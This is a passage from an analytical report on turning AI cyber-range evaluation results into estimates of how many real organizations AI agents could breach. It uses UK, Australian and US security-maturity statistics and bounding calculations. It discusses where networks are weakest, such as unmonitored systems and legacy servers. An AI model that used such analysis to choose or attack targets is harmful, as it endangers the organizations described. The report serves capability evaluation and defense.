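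Results can be compared without making the full profile public. Evaluators could exchange profiles confidentially, let a second assessor from another organization test the range, and publish only the short label, the level of agreement and the reference model's results. UK AISI and CAISI already test models jointly, so they would be good candidates to try this.

When evaluators exchange profiles confidentially, outsiders have to trust them, and some evaluators have something to sell. The Next Web notes that Booz Allen released its index alongside a product for disrupting AI attackers, and that nobody has independently verified the company's claim that such methods cut attackers' success by more than 95%. Evaluators could reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full profile on the day of the test and the profile itself once they retire the range. Anyone could then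 check that the evaluators hadn't changed the profile after seeing the results, although the hash wouldn't prove that the profile was accurate.

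## How do labeled results relate to the population of real organizations?

Nobody can yet calculate what share of real organizations an AI model could break into. That calculation requires the share of organizations at each level of a framework and the model's success rate at each level, and the public figures for both are patchy.

### How many organizations reach each level?

The most useful data comes from the UK and Australia.

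| Measure | Population | Share | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | UK businesses | 24% | Aug–Dec 2025 | Self-reported |
| Cyber Essentials certificate | UK businesses | 5% | Aug–Dec 2025 | Self-reported |
| Cyber Essentials certificate | UK businesses with employees | 3.3% | Year to June 2026 | Certificates issued |
| Cyber Essentials Plus certificate | UK businesses with employees | 1.1% | Year to June 2026 | Certificates issued after an outside technical audit |
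| Essential Eight Level Two or higher | Australian federal bodies | 22% | June 2025 | Self-reported |

The first two rows come from *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a representative survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It covered 2,112 businesses, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Essentials in 2026*. More businesses reported having the five controls (24%) than recognized the scheme when the interviewer named it (17%), so many of them presumably described their security in general without checking it against the scheme's requirements.

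Other surveys give quite different figures. Computer Weekly reports that 30% of businesses in another government study, the *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, said they adhered to Cyber Essentials in mid-2025. That study follows medium and large businesses. A firm can also say it adheres to the scheme without holding a certificate.

The certificate counts are more reliable, but they also have problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* gives the government's total of 61,430 certificates for the year to June 2026, but this counts every Plus holder twice, because an organization needs the basic certificate first. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) removes the double counting, which leaves 46,245, and divides that by the number of UK businesses with employees. The company has an interest in the scheme's growth, but it publishes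 the figures behind its calculation.

Comparing its rates with the survey shows how uncertain even a simple yes-or-no label can be:

| Size of business | Say they hold a certificate | Certificates per 100 businesses | Plus certificates per 100 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10–49 staff) | 12% | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Large (250 or more) | 35% | 51.6 | 25.8 |

CyberSmart's certification rates are higher than the survey's for large companies but lower for small ones. Large companies can hold several certificates for different networks, which raises CyberSmart's count, and the person who answers the survey may not know about all of them. Some small firms may think they are certified when their certificate has expired. CyberSmart's rates are probably also a little too high overall, because its four size bands add up to every certificate issued. That total seems to include certificates held by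 charities and public bodies, but CyberSmart divides it by the number of businesses alone.

Certificates from that year aren't all based on the same requirements, either. The scheme became stricter in April 2026, but ITPro reports that existing accounts had six months to comply.

Australia publishes the best data on a framework with several levels. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) draws on a survey that 180 federal bodies answered, or 94% of those eligible. It found that 22% reached Level Two or higher, up from 15% a year earlier. The results for the individual strategies were much more varied:

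| Strategy | Bodies at Level Two or higher |
|---|---|
| Restrict Office macros | 81% |
| Regular backups | 67% |
| Patch operating systems | 62% |
| Patch applications | 56% |
| Harden user applications | 49% |
| Application control | 48% |
| Restrict administrator privileges | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 34% |

The largest public assessment based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework is an annual review of US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025) reports that 4,151 organizations took part between October 2024 and February 2025, 85% of them local. They scored themselves from 1 to 7, with 5 as the recommended score. This scale differs from NIST's four Tiers, so the scores don't show how many of these governments are at Tier 2.

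### How much of this has anyone checked?

Outsiders have checked very little of this data. The US review is an anonymous self-assessment, and the Australian bodies reported their own levels. ASD's experts assessed only seven high-priority bodies in person that year. The UK's Cyber Essentials Plus is the only scheme in the table that requires technical tests by an outsider, and it covers about one business in a hundred.

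Australian government bodies also look much better or worse depending on the questions asked. ASD (2026) says 79% reported effective compliance on technology security in a separate assessment of compliance with government security policy. That result is far more favorable than the 22%, though the two exercises use different methods and don't cover exactly the same bodies.

ASD does measure some things directly, by scanning internet-facing government systems. In May 2025, 85% of the government's email domains had effective security protocols, and 52% of its mail servers had effective encryption. These scans are good evidence of what is visible from outside, but they can't show how administrators log in or whether anyone reads the alerts. Those practices matter more to an agent that starts inside the network.

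For detection, the main figures come from vendors. CardinalOps, for example, found that companies miss 79% of ATT&CK techniques. For response, Infosecurity Magazine cites a survey by the security company ESET of 500 small and medium-sized UK firms, in which the average respondent took over four weeks to identify and recover from a breach. That figure combines detection with recovery, so it doesn't measure how quickly a firm could have isolated a machine.

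### From levels to a share of organizations

Suppose good data did exist. If $p_k$ is the share of organizations at level $k$ and $s_k$ is the model's success rate against networks at that level, the expected share of organizations breached is

$$B = \sum_k p_k s_k$$

Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

| Level | Share of organizations | Model's success rate | Share of all organizations breached |
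|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| One | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| Two | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Three | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Total | 100% | – | 61% |

Nearly all of the 61% comes from the two lowest levels. A Level Three range represents only one organization in 20 here, so several realistic ranges at Levels Zero and One would be more useful for estimating the national risk.

The total also depends on whether the model starts with access to the network. AISI's agents do, so success rates from its ranges would give the share of organizations a model could compromise once inside. Suppose the model could get that access at 80% of Level Zero organizations, 50% at Level One, 20% at Level Two and 10% at Level Three. Multiplying each row by these rates brings the total down from 61% to 40%.

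A 60% success rate at Level One could mean that the model succeeds in 60% of its attempts on every Level One network, or that it always breaks into 60% of these networks and never into the others. If the model attacks each organization once, it breaks into about 60% of them in either case. If it can try ten times, it breaks into nearly every network in the first case but still only 60% in the second. Repeated runs on a single range can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators would need several different ranges at each level.

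An estimate also has to state which population it covers. Of the 1.4 million UK businesses with employees, 81% have fewer than 10 staff and only 0.6% have 250 or more. A claim about "half of UK businesses" would therefore mostly describe very small firms, few of which have anything like Zero Energy's three Active Directory forests. An estimate for a government or an insurer might be more useful if it weighted organizations by number of staff or customer records, or gave a separate total for each size band.

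### When only one level has been tested

Evaluators usually have results from one or two ranges and not from every level. They can still get a range of possible totals if they assume that a network at a lower level is never harder to breach than one at a higher level. The model's success rate at the tested level $j$ is then the least it would achieve at any level below, so

$$B \geq s_j \sum_{k \leq j} p_k$$

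The same assumption gives a maximum. The model might succeed every time below level $j$, but it can't do better above level $j$ than it did at $j$. With the invented numbers from before, where the true total is 61%, the results are:

| The only level tested | Success rate there | Organizations at or below it | Minimum breached | Maximum breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 90% | 40% | 36% | 90% |
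| One | 60% | 75% | 45% | 76% |
| Two | 20% | 95% | 19% | 80% |
| Three | 5% | 100% | 5% | 95% |

A test at Level One narrows the answer the most, because many organizations are near that level and neither success nor failure by the model is nearly certain. A failure on a very hard range provides almost no information about the population, though a success would provide a great deal if the assumption holds.

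The Australian figures show how strong such a claim could become. Suppose a model solved a Level Two range in 12 of 12 runs. The lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate is 74%, and 78% of Australian federal bodies are below Level Two. Multiplying the two gives at least 58% of federal bodies, before counting those exactly at Level Two, which a newspaper could fairly describe as most of the government.

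Zero Energy doesn't support that claim. The range would be rated Level Zero under the Essential Eight because of its old patches, and ASD's published shares don't separate Level Zero from Level One. Even with a Level Two range, the 58% figure would depend on one network resembling hundreds of others and on the assumption about lower levels.

### Is a lower-level network ever harder to breach?

A body can be at Level Zero on the Essential Eight because of its backups alone and still protect its administrator accounts very well. This kind of mismatch is common in ASD's figures, where 46% of bodies restrict administrator privileges at Level Two or higher but only 22% reach that level overall. About 24% therefore have strong restrictions but a lower overall level, which is nearly a third of all bodies below Level Two. An intruder who needs an administrator's login may find these networks as hard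 to break into as a Level Two network, or harder if the rest of their setup is unusual.

Response can also reverse the order, as the example of the analyst at the invented accounting firm suggests. DSIT found that 44% of businesses with fewer than 10 staff use an external cyber security provider. Some of these providers probably only install software, but a small uncertified firm whose provider isolates machines at night could outlast a certified firm that nobody monitors.

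Some networks don't contain what the model attacked. A ten-person company with laptops and cloud accounts may have no Active Directory to take over. It could score badly on every framework and still not be vulnerable to an attack that works on Zero Energy, though a different attack might easily succeed.

The strict assumption is therefore false, but the minimum still holds if the average success rate across lower-level networks is at least as high as the rate at the tested level. That condition is much more plausible, because organizations that neglect one safeguard tend to neglect others. ASD's figures imply that fewer than 1% of bodies would reach Level Two in all eight strategies if the strategies were unrelated, but 22% actually do. An organization's overall level is therefore evidence about the rest of its defenses.

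Even the average version could fail if nobody responds to alerts on the tested range, as on AISI's, because somebody does respond at many real organizations. It is safest to apply the minimum only to organizations where nobody responds, but no national survey counts them. DSIT's closest figures are that 30% of UK businesses monitor users and 25% have a formal incident response plan, but a business can do both and still have nobody responding to alerts overnight.

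### What one label hides inside an organization

A range has one set of defenses, but a real organization can have dozens, and an attacker may need only the weakest. ASD's scans show that in May 2025, 32% of government web servers had effective encryption, but only 4% of government bodies had it on at least 90% of their servers. A body could therefore have effective encryption on many servers and still lack it on many others.

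This problem is worse for larger companies. Suppose each office independently has a 10% chance of containing a badly neglected server. A company with 20 offices then has an 88% chance of having at least one such server. A certificate that covers one office's network provides little evidence about the other 19.

Legacy systems are one reason for the unevenness. In ASD's survey, 59% of bodies said legacy technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, and ASD warns that attackers can use such systems to reach more modern ones. Bodies most often kept them because they lacked dedicated funding or a workable replacement. Zero Energy had no such systems, which probably made it harder to break into than a real network with the same administrator controls.

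The absence of real users matters in the same direction. Employees open attachments, reuse passwords and save logins in the wrong places, and their ordinary activity gives an intruder something to hide in. Phishing, the most common attack in DSIT's survey, reached 38% of businesses, but nobody can phish a range without staff. (Users occasionally help the defense by reporting something odd.)

AISI says most organizations rely on cloud identity. This could raise or lower the success rate, so adjusting a result from Zero Energy for it would require a test that includes the cloud.

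### The NCSC's comparison

The NCSC has come closest to an official statement about the population of real organizations. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks.

Haigh's reasoning is an informal version of the minimum. The models broke into Zero Energy, which he said may be more secure than many live networks, so they could probably break into some of those. "Some share" is a cautious claim because it would be true at 1% or at 60%. It requires only that a modest number of UK companies have weaker controls than Zero Energy and no one monitoring their networks, and it would be surprising if there were none.

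The NCSC hasn't published the evidence needed to turn the claim into a percentage. It also doesn't see a random sample of companies. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* notes that the agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the past year, and organizations that report attacks may have weaker defenses than the rest, or may be better at noticing intruders.

Together, the router fault and Haigh's caveats in Infosecurity Magazine about hardened organizations and capable security teams rule out using the 100% success rate as $s_k$ for any level. The caveats don't undermine the claim about some share of networks.

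The Record reports that in April, AISI described its test environments, which then included The Last Ones, as deliberately simplified and easier to compromise than real systems. Real companies' preventive defenses may therefore often be stronger than those in The Last Ones but weaker than those in Zero Energy. The two ranges don't give a similar lower and upper bound for companies' ability to respond to attacks, because neither range had a team to act on alerts.

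The security gap between companies may also be growing. For 2027, the NCSC forecasts a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. An average maturity score would not show this divide. With the invented success rates above, a country split evenly between Levels Zero and Three would have 48% of its organizations breached, while one split evenly between Levels One and Two would have 40%, though both average 1.5.

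### Where there is no usable data

Even the best national figures have large gaps. Australia's report covers federal bodies but not private companies, and the US review covers neither companies nor the federal government. The UK's surveys cover businesses and charities, but they measure whether basic controls are present, not maturity levels. In UK central government, independent reviewers in the GovAssure program check important systems against the Cyber Assessment Framework. This is better evidence than a survey, but the reviewers rate selected systems, not whole organizations.

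Some of the frameworks seem to have no public population figures. There is no national count of organizations that have implemented all 56 IG1 safeguards, or of those at each C2M2 level or RAND security level. Comparable data is also missing for most other countries, as are response times for ordinary companies anywhere. Confidentiality is part of the reason. ASD doesn't name the bodies in its report because details about their defenses could make them targets, and operators of power grids or hospitals have the same worry.

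Aggregated results would avoid most of that risk. The NCSC plans to launch a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, which will vet suppliers that imitate attackers on clients' networks. Those suppliers could record each client's verified safeguards, whether the intrusion succeeded and how long the defenders took to respond. The NCSC could use these records to publish totals by level and size without naming anyone. Evaluators could then build ranges to match the most common combinations, starting with the networks where nobody responded.
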